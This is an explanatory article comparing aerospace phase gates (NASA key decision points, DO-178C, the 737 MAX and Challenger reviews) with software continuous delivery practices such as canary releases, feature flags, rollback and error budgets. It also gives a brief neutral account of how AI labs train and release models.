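# Continuous delivery and phase gates: how software, aerospace and frontier AI labs decide to release

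## Two ways to decide when a product is ready

Aerospace teams usually hold a product back until a review accepts evidence that it is ready. Companies that run websites and online services more often release a change to a few users, watch what happens, and withdraw it if it fails. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also have to decide when each new version is ready to release.

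### A flight-control change and a checkout page

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes, a bad reading from a single sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which moves a surface on the tail to push the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected this, the software could push the nose down again. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. Boeing then had to change the software and show the change was sound before any passenger flew with it.

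Returning the 737 MAX to service meant producing evidence about rare events. One requirement was that safe flight must not depend on how fast the crew reacted after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system (the tail surface and its controls). According to the FAA (2020), the review lasted more than 22 months. Its staff spent over 60,000 hours on it and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator testing. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the steps. Engineers tested the software under failure conditions, and crews from four airlines took part in workload tests. Auditors checked that the code carried out the written safety requirements. A period of public comment followed the certification flights, and a board of experts who had played no part in the original certification reviewed Boeing's proposals throughout. The FAA approved the design on 17 November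 2020 and lifted the grounding the next day. It had also certified the original MCAS, so passing a gate does not guarantee that a product is safe.

*Practical Guide to Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Henne and Sommerfield, 2007) describes how an online shop, Doctor FootCare, lost 90% of its revenue after replacing its checkout page with a version that differed in nine ways. Most of the changes were improvements. The loss came from a box for a coupon code, which made customers wonder whether other people had discounts and they were paying too much. Once the shop removed the box, the new page turned visits into purchases at a rate 6.5% higher than the old one.

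Before customers saw that page, its designers needed to know little more than that it loaded and took payments safely. They could hardly have known how shoppers would react. The fault lay in that reaction, so a review board could have studied the page for a month and still approved it. Kohavi and colleagues conclude that the success of a new design is very hard to predict, and they advise companies to test designs by showing the old and new versions to randomly chosen users. If a bug turns up, the company stops the experiment and returns everyone to the old version.

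Airlines can also return to an earlier software version, though it is harder for them. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude. The incident injured several passengers and crew, according to *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025) by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Airbus (2025) found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. One of the aircraft's flight-control computers had the newest software, and reverting to the previous version removed the risk, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). On 28 November EASA, the European regulator, ordered airlines to make the affected computers safe before the next flight. The order covered some 6,000 aircraft.

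Most of the aircraft needed about three hours of work each, according to an Airbus estimate reported by AeroMorning. About 1,000 of the oldest needed hardware work, which took longer. By the following morning, American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to change. Jetstar and All Nippon Airways cancelled around 90 flights each, and Avianca stopped selling tickets until 8 December. Airbus had designed the withdrawn update to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. Airlines kept carrying passengers on aircraft with the faulty version during the 29 days between the incident and the order.

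### The terms

A phase gate is a review that a project must pass, on stated evidence, before its next phase begins. Unlike a progress meeting, a phase gate lets reviewers send the work back or end it. NASA's equivalent is the key decision point, which the agency's Goddard centre described as a way to force "a conscious decision" by management on whether a project is ready to move on.

Continuous delivery means keeping software ready to release at all times and releasing small changes often through an automated pipeline, a chain of programs that builds, tests and installs the software. Jez Humble, one of the engineers who started the movement, defines it in InformIT's *Principles of Continuous Delivery* as the ability to get changes to users "safely and quickly in a sustainable way", where sustainable means without working evenings and weekends. A team can have that ability and use it sparingly,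 so the entry *Continuous Delivery* on the programmer Martin Fowler's website distinguishes it from continuous deployment, in which every change that passes through the pipeline goes live automatically.

Deployment installs a version on working machines, and release lets users reach it, sometimes much later. *Canary Release* (2014) describes a team that installs a new version on some of its servers while no users can reach them, and sends a few users there only when it is happy with the result. This begins a canary release, in which the team gives the new version a small share of traffic and compares it with the old version before going further. The name comes from the caged birds that miners carried underground, because gas would kill the bird before it killed the miners. A staged rollout widens access in steps, with a decision at each step.

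A feature flag is a setting that turns a function on or off for chosen users without installing new software. Facebook showed its first canary only to its own employees and switched on all the flags for them, so that they would run into problems with new features early. Rollback means returning users to an earlier version.

Engineers disagree slightly about how distinct canary releases are from A/B tests, which compare two versions on randomly divided users. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". *Canary Release* favors keeping them separate because a canary is meant to catch faults within minutes or hours, while an A/B test may need days of data to show which version does better.

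### Where the two methods came from

Phased review is the older of the two. Firms that built large chemical and mechanical plants used it from the 1940s on. In 1958 the American Association of Cost Engineers defined four standard classes of cost estimate to match the stages at which managers approved a project. A manager could then approve a cheap feasibility study without committing the firm to the whole plant.

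NASA took up the approach in the 1960s. Its *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968) say the purpose is to give managers an adequate basis for deciding how far to commit themselves, and add that the work described for each phase is not a checklist. In the first phase, called Phase A, NASA analyzed concepts and feasibility. *NASA 1960s-1970s "Phase" Terminology Explained* (2023) points out that this label explains report titles such as "Phase A Shuttle Studies".

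Software companies worked in a similar way for decades. A team wrote down what a program should do, built it, tested it near the end and then shipped everything at once, perhaps every year or every few years. People called this the waterfall, after a diagram in a paper by the engineer Winston Royce in which the work runs down from each phase to the next. Humble recalls that the founders of continuous delivery were sick of "crazy releases" that took up their weekends. Large releases were also rare, and Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* observes that a company that launches a product every three years never gathers enough experience to build a mature launch process.

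The web removed much of the reason for waiting. A company could change the software on its own servers without installing anything on its customers' machines. Some teams were already deploying frequently by then. In his introduction to Humble and Farley's *Continuous Delivery* (2010), Fowler remembers visiting a team at a Swiss insurance company in the late 1990s that put its software into production every night. The book became the standard account of how to do this. In May 2011 Amazon was changing its live systems every 11.6 seconds on average, a rate of more than 7,000 changes a day, according to O'Reilly's *The case for continuous delivery*.

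Continuous delivery, the newer method, came with a different view of how to achieve quality. *Principles*, a short statement of the ideas behind it, begins with "Build quality in" and cites W. Edwards Deming, a management thinker who told manufacturers to stop depending on inspection. Phase gates are a kind of inspection, and few large companies do without inspection entirely. Google, which has launched as many as 70 changes in a week, has a team of engineers who go through a checklist with the developers and approve launches they judge safe.

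### What an AI lab releases

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model with ordinary software around it. The model is a very large collection of learned numbers called weights. When a user types a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, runs them through a long calculation with the weights, and produces the answer a piece at a time. A training program, not a programmer, sets the weights. It gives the model huge amounts of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

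A model fresh from this stage can continue a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it behaves. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also have it produce its own answers, score them by human ratings or automatic checks, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools such as a web browser, and decline certain requests. A lab can also post-train an already released model further and release the result as an update.

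The system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model, which the model receives along with whatever the user types. It might set the tone of the answers, give today's date or rule out certain subjects. An engineer can rewrite it in minutes without changing the weights. A lab also maintains separate software that blocks some requests and answers. So when a chatbot's behavior changes from one day to the next, the user often cannot tell whether it has new weights or the same weights with new instructions.

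Labs offer models in two forms, hosted and downloadable. A hosted model's weights stay on machines run by the developer or a business partner, and users send text over the internet and receive text back. The developer chooses which version each user gets, so it can run a canary release or a rollback much as a website's operator can. It can also let its own staff use a model for weeks before the public does, which is called internal deployment. With a downloadable model, the developer publishes the weights, and other people can run the model on their own computers and post-train it as they like. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot make anyone switch to it.

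### Three assumptions behind the software method

Engineers who release software by trying each change on a few users rely on three assumptions about their product, often without needing to state them. These assumptions hold for a checkout page, so the method works there.

They assume that changes are small and separable, so that they can remove one and the rest will work as before. Google tells its engineers to put "small, self-contained changes" into each release because a release that contains less is easier to undo when a bug appears. The fault is also easier to trace. Doctor FootCare had nine differences to sort through, more than the method recommends, but each was a distinct feature of a web page, so the shop could remove the coupon box and keep the other eight.

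Another assumption is that failures show quickly. A canary release is useful only if somebody can tell a bad version from a good one while few people have it. The fault has to occur among the trial's users while the trial is running, and it has to change a metric that the team is watching. For a web service, the choice of metrics is fairly obvious. Google recommends error codes and response times for its example of a simple service, because users notice when a page fails or loads slowly. Its engineers admit that what counts as a problem "isn't always objective", and they warn against ending a trial after a handful of requests. Some measurements need more time or more users to give a clear signal. The wait is still usually short, and a shop that lost nine-tenths of its sales would see the drop in its own accounts.

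The last assumption is that a release is easy to reverse. In *Canary Release*, the team rolls back by simply sending users to the old version again until it has fixed the new one. How easy this is depends on who controls the machines. Google can fix a bug in Gmail within hours or days, but when it prepared to launch Android, its phone software, it found that it couldn't do the same on mobile devices. *Canary Release* notes that developers also have less control over when people upgrade programs on their own computers.

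Judging how easily a release can be reversed also means counting the harm done before the old version is restored. Google accepts that some defects will reach users however good the tests are, and a canary release limits how many people they affect. For a shop, the harm is mostly lost sales. The A320 software took about three hours to replace on most aircraft, which is not long for an airliner. But EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) describes a worst case in which the elevator, the control surface that pitches the nose up or down, moves in a way that loads the aircraft beyond its structural limits, and reinstalling the old software would not repair the damage.

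## How phase gates work in aerospace

### One telescope through its reviews

NASA plans to operate the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope about a million miles from Earth, too far for astronauts to repair it as they repaired Hubble. The project's lifetime budget is $4.3 billion. A NASA project has to pass five key decision points before launch, and a sixth comes at the end of the mission. According to NASA Goddard, the agency introduced these gates after criticism from Congress's auditors and other outside reviewers.

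The table below follows NPR 7120.5, the requirements that NASA (2024) sets for space flight projects.

| Gate | Reviews before it | What the project must show |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mission concept | The mission meets a need and the concept is feasible |
| B | System requirements; mission or system definition | The overall design is credible and NASA can probably afford it |
| C | Preliminary design | The preliminary design meets its requirements, with enough money and time to build it |
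| D | Critical design; system integration | The design is sound and the team is ready to assemble and test the spacecraft |
| E | Operational readiness; flight or mission readiness | Hardware, software, staff and procedures are ready for launch |
| F | Decommissioning | The team can shut the mission down and dispose of the spacecraft safely |

The project team produces the evidence. At gate C, where NASA commits to a cost and a launch date, this includes an estimate of the chance of finishing both on time and within budget. The team bases the estimate on the remaining work, what each piece should cost and what might go wrong. NASA normally budgets for a 70% chance.

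A Standing Review Board, whose members are independent of the project and subject to conflict-of-interest rules, conducts most of the reviews together with the project's managers. The board only advises. For a project that costs more than $2 billion, NASA's associate administrator decides after also hearing from the project team, the NASA center that runs the project and a council of senior managers, then signs a memorandum that records the decision and any conditions.

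According to NASA's companion handbook to NPR 7120.5 (2024), the associate administrator can approve the next phase, approve it with follow-up work, or refuse. NASA (2019) calls conditions that a project must clear within an agreed time "liens". A project that fails a gate can return later with better evidence, or NASA can terminate it, according to *NASA Program/Project Life Cycle*.

NASA sent the Roman Space Telescope back to its team once, in 2017, before gate B. An outside panel had found that the mission had grown too large for its budget, and the agency's head of science told the team to cut the estimated cost from $3.6 billion to $3.2 billion. Roman passed gate B the next year. Its budget later rose again, partly because of the pandemic.

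In August 2025 engineers put the telescope and its instruments in a vacuum chamber and exposed them to the extreme temperatures of space. One of the main instrument's 18 detectors could not transmit scientific data, according to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), an annual report by Congress's auditors. The team reprogrammed the electronics and confirmed that the fix worked. Engineers also found microscopic ice on the detectors, which could distort the measurements. When they shipped the telescope to the launch site in June 2026, they were still working on ways to reduce the humidity there and to clear the ice in space. Mission managers held a flight readiness review on 21 August (NASA, 2026). After a launch readiness review a week later, NASA declared the telescope "go" for launch (NASA, 2026).

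### Readiness levels and investment gates

NASA uses a scale of nine technology readiness levels to give reviewers a common way to describe how far along a new technology is. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 3, a laboratory experiment has shown that the idea can work. At level 6, engineers have tested a prototype in conditions like those it will meet in use, and at level 9, the technology has worked on a real mission. Projects generally aim for level 6 by the preliminary design review, because NASA makes its main financial commitment at the gate that follows. The agency's rulebook for systems engineering, *NPR 7123.1D*, has appendices with the scale and the criteria for entering and passing each review.

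A readiness level applies only to a particular use. Europa Clipper, a spacecraft bound for Jupiter, was built with an established type of transistor. But in May 2024 NASA learned that similar transistors had failed in tests at lower doses of radiation than expected, and Jupiter's radiation is intense. Engineers studied the parts for months, and before the final gate NASA announced that their analysis suggested the transistors could support the planned mission. SpaceNews reported that the mission passed that gate on 9 September, a month before its October launch window opened.

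Many companies outside aerospace use gates mainly to decide which projects to fund. Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, set out the best-known version in a 1990 article, *Stage-Gate Systems*. A new product goes through stages, from a quick assessment of the idea to full production. Before each stage, senior managers who control the money review the results so far, along with factors such as market size and expected profit. They can fund the next stage, kill the project, put it on hold or send it back for more work.

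If those managers approve a poor product, the company loses money, but they can still cancel it at the next gate. Canceling a good product also costs money, so they try to balance the two mistakes. At a safety gate, a wrong approval may kill passengers who had no part in the decision, so it makes sense to accept more delay and to hold back some products that would have been safe.

NASA's gates decide funding as well as technical readiness, so a project can stop without having failed a test. GAO reports that NASA has indefinitely postponed gate C for an instrument to map wildfires and volcanic hot spots, because the agency's 2025 spending plan did not provide for the next phase. NASA also began closing down its program to bring rock samples back from Mars after the White House called it unaffordable.

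### Software that must almost never fail

Regulators expect each type of catastrophic failure on an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. A catastrophic failure is one that would probably destroy the aircraft or kill many people aboard. For software, developers usually show they have taken enough care by following DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that the FAA and EASA accept.

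Work under DO-178C starts by assigning the software one of five levels, based on the worst that could happen to the aircraft if the software went wrong. Each level has objectives, such as showing that every requirement has a test. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking, which the standard calls independence.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
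|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work or some inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The tests also become more demanding. At level C, they must run every statement in the program at least once. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes of every decision in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the software allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether reverse thrust is allowed.

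None of this measures how often the software will fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explain why testing alone cannot supply that number. The two NASA researchers take a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

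μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

Testers who run *n* copies at once, replacing any that fail, should expect to wait μ*r*/*n* hours to see *r* failures. With one copy, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and a test that stopped there could, about half the time, accept a system ten times worse than required. Waiting for three failures would be more reliable but would take 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

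Their example is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours, but even the looser target is impractical to test in flight. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each carrying passengers for 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli also consider two shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they are found and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. This works if the versions fail independently. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together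 far more often than independence would predict.

Certification therefore relies on evidence about how a team designed, wrote and checked the software. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from measurements taken during development, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes it. But nobody can show by experiment that following a particular process produces software this reliable either. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that the choice between methods must depend on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. DO-178C also mostly concerns whether software meets its requirements, so a team can follow it carefully and still build the wrong thing if those requirements are wrong.

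### Two gates that failed

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Cold stiffened the rubber seals between the boosters' segments, and hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights. The forecast was around freezing, and the engineers wanted to wait until the seals were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest flight so far.

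NASA's booster managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and recommended launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice in a readiness review. They had some worrying data but no proof. Under the usual burden of proof, that data would have been enough to keep the shuttle on the ground.

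The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that NASA had already listed the seals as a launch constraint, a problem to resolve before flying, and had then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Each safe return made the damage to the seals look more acceptable. Nobody raised the seals at Challenger's formal flight readiness review, and the officials who gave the final approval did not know about the engineers' objection the night before.

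NASA now has engineering, safety and medical officials, called Technical Authorities, whose funding does not come from the projects they oversee. Under NASA's requirements, an employee can raise a formal dissent at least two levels of management above the original decision and appeal as far as the agency's head. People who would face a risk to their lives must formally consent to it. A project manager may proceed during a dispute but must inform senior managers.

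The gate that Boeing's 737 MAX passed before its two crashes was weak in other ways. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough specialists to do it all. On the MAX, it delegated most of the work to Boeing. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which about four in ten respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus, and these employees depended on Boeing for their careers.

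Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, as "major" in normal flight, assuming that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. House investigators found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. A catastrophic rating would have made it very hard to justify relying on a single sensor. Late in the program, Boeing also extended MCAS to low speeds and made it more powerful, and some FAA staff who needed to know about these changes did not. The gate had criteria, but Boeing, the company seeking approval, made the judgment that determined which ones applied.

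The FAA had another chance to act after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Test flights that accept a loss

SpaceX developed its Starship rocket by flying prototypes that it expected to lose. The first complete Starship flew in April 2023. It wrecked its launch pad and blew up about four minutes after launch. SpaceX made dozens of changes and flew again in November. This approach is closer to the software industry's, and it gave engineers flight data from a full-size rocket that they could not have got from a design review.

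Nobody was on board. SpaceX could accept losing the rocket and was already building others. The failures were also obvious, and instruments transmitted data until the end, so the engineers learned something from each explosion.

SpaceX still had to pass a gate meant to protect the public. It needed an FAA license for each flight, and the rules limit expected public casualties to one per 10,000 launches. After the first explosion, the FAA grounded Starship until SpaceX had made the changes the agency required. Even so, in January 2025 another Starship broke up and scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands, forcing airliners to divert.

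SpaceX works differently when it carries people. NASA certified its Crew Dragon capsule for regular astronaut flights in November 2020, after one test flight without a crew and a second with two test pilots who had accepted the risk.

### Four features of a strong gate

These cases suggest four things to look for in any gate, including those at AI labs.

The people in charge set each gate's criteria in advance. They can change the criteria later if they learn something new, but they should have to give a reason that would still make sense if the project were on schedule. NASA's repeated waivers for the shuttle's seals would have been hard to defend by that standard.

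The burden of proof is on whoever wants to proceed. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the project waits. This matters most for rare failures, because a short run of successes provides very little evidence about them.

An independent judge assesses the evidence. The judge's pay and career should not depend on the project, so a separate job title is not enough. Independence also requires access to the unfavorable results, not just the ones the team chose to present.

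The judge, or the official the judge advises, has real power to refuse. Almost every organization with a gate claims this on paper. A case in which someone refused and the project lost time or money as a result is better evidence.

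## How canary releases, feature flags and rollback work

Software teams check a change before they release it, as NASA's reviewers do, but they run some of the checks only once customers are using it, and they automate many of the decisions. The process often takes a few days.

### One change, step by step

Suppose an online shop has rewritten the part of its website that estimates when an order will arrive. The steps below combine the practices of several companies, and a team might skip some for a minor change.

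A colleague reviews the code first. At Amazon's cloud-computing business, nobody has to approve the change after that, according to AWS (2021). Reviewers look for mistakes in the code and check whether the existing alarms would catch a fault and whether the team could safely undo the change.

Automated tests come next. Unit tests run small pieces of the program with stand-ins for everything else. One of the shop's unit tests might give the code an order placed on a Friday evening and check the date it returns. Integration tests run the whole service on real machines and send it the kinds of requests customers make. If a test fails, the pipeline holds the change back.

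The pipeline then installs the new code on the shop's live machines with its feature flag off. The machines now have both ways of estimating the date, and a line of code selects the new one only if the flag is on, so customers still get the old estimate. The deployment software can decide whether to continue, because at this step there is little to measure except whether the machines start properly and errors stay at their usual level.

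The team can now try the new code on real orders. Software copies each customer's request to the new version, but the customer sees only the old version's answer. Google calls this traffic teeing. Engineers can compare the two answers before discarding the new one. If the dates differ, the engineers have to judge which is better, because they can't tell from the difference alone.

Copying requests to the new version works well for a delivery estimate because calculating a date changes nothing else, but it is harder when a request has lasting effects. Google warns that even made-up requests can be dangerous on a billing system, which might start charging real credit cards. Copies can also distort measurements. If both versions share a cache of recent answers, a customer's request may add the answer to it just before the copy arrives, making the new version look faster than it is.

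Next, the team turns the flag on for the shop's own staff. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, the software consultant Hodgson (2017) calls this a "champagne brunch", after the phrase "drink your own champagne", which means to use your own product. The website can recognize employees by a cookie, a small file in their browsers. Employees use the live site and report anything odd, and the team decides whether to continue the release. They may miss problems that affect customers, because they know the product well and are not a random sample of its users.

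If the staff find nothing serious, the team starts a canary release. In Hodgson's example, it turns the flag on for a random 1% of users. The team can choose them by dividing each account number by 100 and taking everyone with a particular remainder. The same people then stay in the group, so a customer doesn't see one delivery date on the product page and a different one at checkout. The team compares this group with everyone else on technical measures and business figures such as revenue.

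AWS usually tries a new version on one machine instead of a group of users. This "one box" handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. Alarms track the share of requests that fail, how long responses take and how heavily loaded the machines are. Typical and unusually slow responses have separate alarms, because a fault that delays one request in 50 barely changes the typical response time. If an alarm goes off, the deployment software starts restoring the old version, often before the engineer on call responds.

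The one box needs its own alarms because a fault there affects so few requests that the service-wide alarms might not go off.

After that, the release widens in stages that AWS calls waves. The company had 24 regions, or groups of data centers, when it described the process. Updating them one at a time would have been safest but could have taken weeks, so a typical service follows a schedule like this:

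| Stage | Where the new version goes | Minimum wait afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each wave | One box in each place the wave covers | 1 hour |
| Wave 1 | One quiet region | 12 hours |
| Wave 2 | One busy region | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 3 | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 5 | All remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

The quiet region limits the damage from a bad version, and the busy one makes it likely that customers will use every part of the new code. The alarms can stop the release at any point. With extra waits inside each region, a change reaches the whole world in four or five working days.

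Amazon's pipeline doesn't start releases at night or on weekends, when it takes longer to reach an engineer, and many teams avoid Fridays. An urgent security fix can go out faster, but some of Amazon's most experienced engineers must examine it, and people watch the release as it happens.

Once every customer has the new delivery estimate and the team is satisfied with it, an engineer deletes the flag and the old code. Hodgson advises teams not to keep such flags for much longer than a week or two.

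### What feature flags add

A feature flag lets engineers install code at any time and lets someone else choose when to release it. A product manager at a shop might wait for an advertising campaign, or until the feature works with all of the shop's delivery companies. Developers can also put half-finished code on live machines, where it does nothing until someone turns on the flag.

If the new delivery estimate causes trouble, the team can also use the flag to turn it off quickly, without reinstalling anything, as AWS's *Implement change* recommends. Some companies keep permanent flags, called kill switches, for features they can do without in an emergency. On Christmas Eve 2011, a website that let children follow Santa's journey sent Google's satellite-image service more than a million requests a second, 25 times its normal peak. Engineers had built in several kill switches, which they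 named "Make-children-cry switches", to protect the service.

Each feature flag doubles the number of possible combinations of settings, so ten flags allow 1,024 versions of the same program, and nobody is likely to test them all. Turning on a flag can also break a service just as new code can, so AWS sends flag changes through a separate pipeline with the same gradual rollout and automatic rollback.

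### How much a small canary can detect

A canary limits the damage from a bad release in proportion to its size. If the old version rarely fails, then

overall error rate ≈ share of traffic × failure rate of the new version.

In an example from Google, a canary release sends 5% of traffic to a new version that fails 20% of requests, so the overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. Releasing the version to everyone would have made the rate 20%. But engineers might mistake a 1% overall error rate for an ordinary bad day, so they need to measure the canary's error rate separately.

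A small canary also takes longer to reveal a fault. Suppose each request has the same chance *p* of triggering it. The chance that one request avoids the fault is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* requests all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So

chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 requests.

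How long this takes depends on how busy the service is. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, uses an imaginary online game that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. If requests arrive steadily, the waiting times are roughly:

| How often the fault occurs | Requests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time with 5% of traffic | Time with all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 15 | 12 minutes | 36 seconds |
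| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 hours | 12 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 40 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 24 weeks | 8 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | More than 4 years | 12 weeks |

A canary release usually catches a badly broken version but often misses a rare fault, whether in a game or an AI model. Large companies have an advantage because they may receive 3,000 requests a second.

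Some AWS teams require a minimum number of requests before a release can continue, for example 100 requests to a particular function. A hundred requests give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects about 3% of requests, but under a 10% chance of seeing one that affects one request in 1,000. Teams usually have to wait several hours as well, and a busy service will receive far more than 100 requests in that time.

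The task is harder than these sums suggest, because services always produce some errors and an engineer often can't learn anything from a single failure. Suppose the game's old version fails one request in 1,000 and the new version fails two in 1,000. After 3,000 requests each, the old version should have produced about three failures and the new one about six. But a version just as reliable as the old one would produce six or more failures about one time in 12 by chance, so the team needs more requests to be confident that the new version is worse.

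The formula also assumes that the fault is equally likely to affect any request. If it affects only people with one model of phone, and none of them are in the canary group, more requests from that group won't reveal the fault.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A canary release is a small experiment, and the new version can look better or worse than it is for reasons unrelated to the change. Google lists several conditions for a useful result.

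The traffic sent to a canary has to be representative. Slow database queries and competition between programs for the same resources often cause trouble only under heavy load, so an overnight trial may miss them. A service that handles many kinds of request also needs a larger trial than one whose requests are nearly all alike.

The measurements have to indicate real problems, and engineers have to be able to trace a difference back to the change. Failed requests and slow responses are more useful measurements than processor use, which can rise without affecting users. Even error counts can mislead, because a broken link posted on a popular forum can produce thousands of missing-page errors while the software is working correctly.

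Measuring too many things makes false alarms more common, and engineers start to ignore them. Google advises using at most a dozen measures, and relying on the clearest ones, such as crashes, while the canary is small.

Teams also have to keep the canary separate from the control group, the part of the service still running the old version, though complete separation is rarely possible. The two may share a database, and a faulty canary that overloads it will slow both versions down. A comparison would then show no difference even though both are slow, so engineers should also set absolute limits on performance. Also, if the canary answers a customer's first request wrongly, that customer's next request may go to the old version and cause an error there.

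Some teams replace the old version entirely and compare the service before and after. This avoids running two versions at once, but people use many services differently on weekdays and weekends, and engineers can easily mistake that difference for an effect of the release. Testing two changes on overlapping groups can similarly lead engineers to confuse the effects of one change with those of the other, and Google strongly recommends running one canary at a time.

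Even a simultaneous comparison can be unfair if the old version has been running for weeks, because it may have stored recent answers that make it faster. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the canary, with the same number of machines and amount of traffic.

Finally, the trial has to last at least as long as one unit of work. A website usually answers a request within seconds, but a program that converts videos may need hours for one film, and a shorter canary would end before the film was done. Similarly, the shop's page loads in a second, but nobody knows whether its delivery estimate was right until the parcel arrives, perhaps a week later. An hour-long canary could show that the page still works but not that the estimates have improved.

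### Programs that judge canaries

Google built a service to make these comparisons for its engineers. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that the service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A separate tool installs the new version on a few machines and calls the service, which compares those machines with a control group on measures such as crashes and failed requests. The service uses at least five minutes of data and returns a pass or a fail. One failed check is normally enough to fail the canary. Depending on the result, the installation tool continues the release, rolls it back or alerts an engineer.

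The service learns from earlier releases which differences are normal for each program. This prevents some false alarms, but if engineers keep retrying a version that failed for a good reason, the service eventually treats the bad behavior as normal and passes it. NASA's managers came to accept problems with the space shuttle's seals in a similar way.

Engineers could also ignore a failed canary, and some did and released a broken version. Davidovič and Beyer attribute this largely to mistrust of complicated automation. In response, the developers added plain-language explanations of the service's verdicts.

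The outages that the service prevented are hard to count because they never happened. The developers considered ignoring some failed verdicts at random to see what followed, but decided against it, partly because outages vary so much in size that they didn't expect a clear answer. Instead, they studied large outages that the service had missed and added features that would have caught them.

Davidovič and Beyer conclude that the service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to require a formal investigation. They found that such investigations were noticeably more common in groups that didn't use it, but those groups may have differed in other ways, such as having older software or less interest in reliability.

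Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. Davidovich and Chamley report this figure in an article written to promote a release tool that Google helped build, and they don't explain how Waze arrived at it. Still, a quarter is a fairly modest estimate.

The pipeline that Waze was testing waited for a person to confirm the result of the automatic comparison. Davidovich and Chamley recommend this step while a team is still learning whether it can trust its settings. They also suggest running the comparison on two identical copies of the old version, which should always pass, and on a deliberately broken version, which should always fail.

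### The error budget

Product developers want to release new features quickly, while the engineers who run the service want it to stay up. *(Un)Reliability Budgets* (Roth, 2015) describes how Google settled arguments between the two groups by agreeing in advance on how many failures to allow.

The product's managers set a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. Thurgood's game receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, so its budget is 1,000 errors. The monitoring system counts the errors, and developers can keep releasing changes as long as some of the budget is left. If errors exceed the budget, all releases except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults stop until the service is back within its target. The company's chief technology officer settles disputes.

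Stopping releases helps because changes cause so many of the failures, roughly 70% of outages according to Thurgood.

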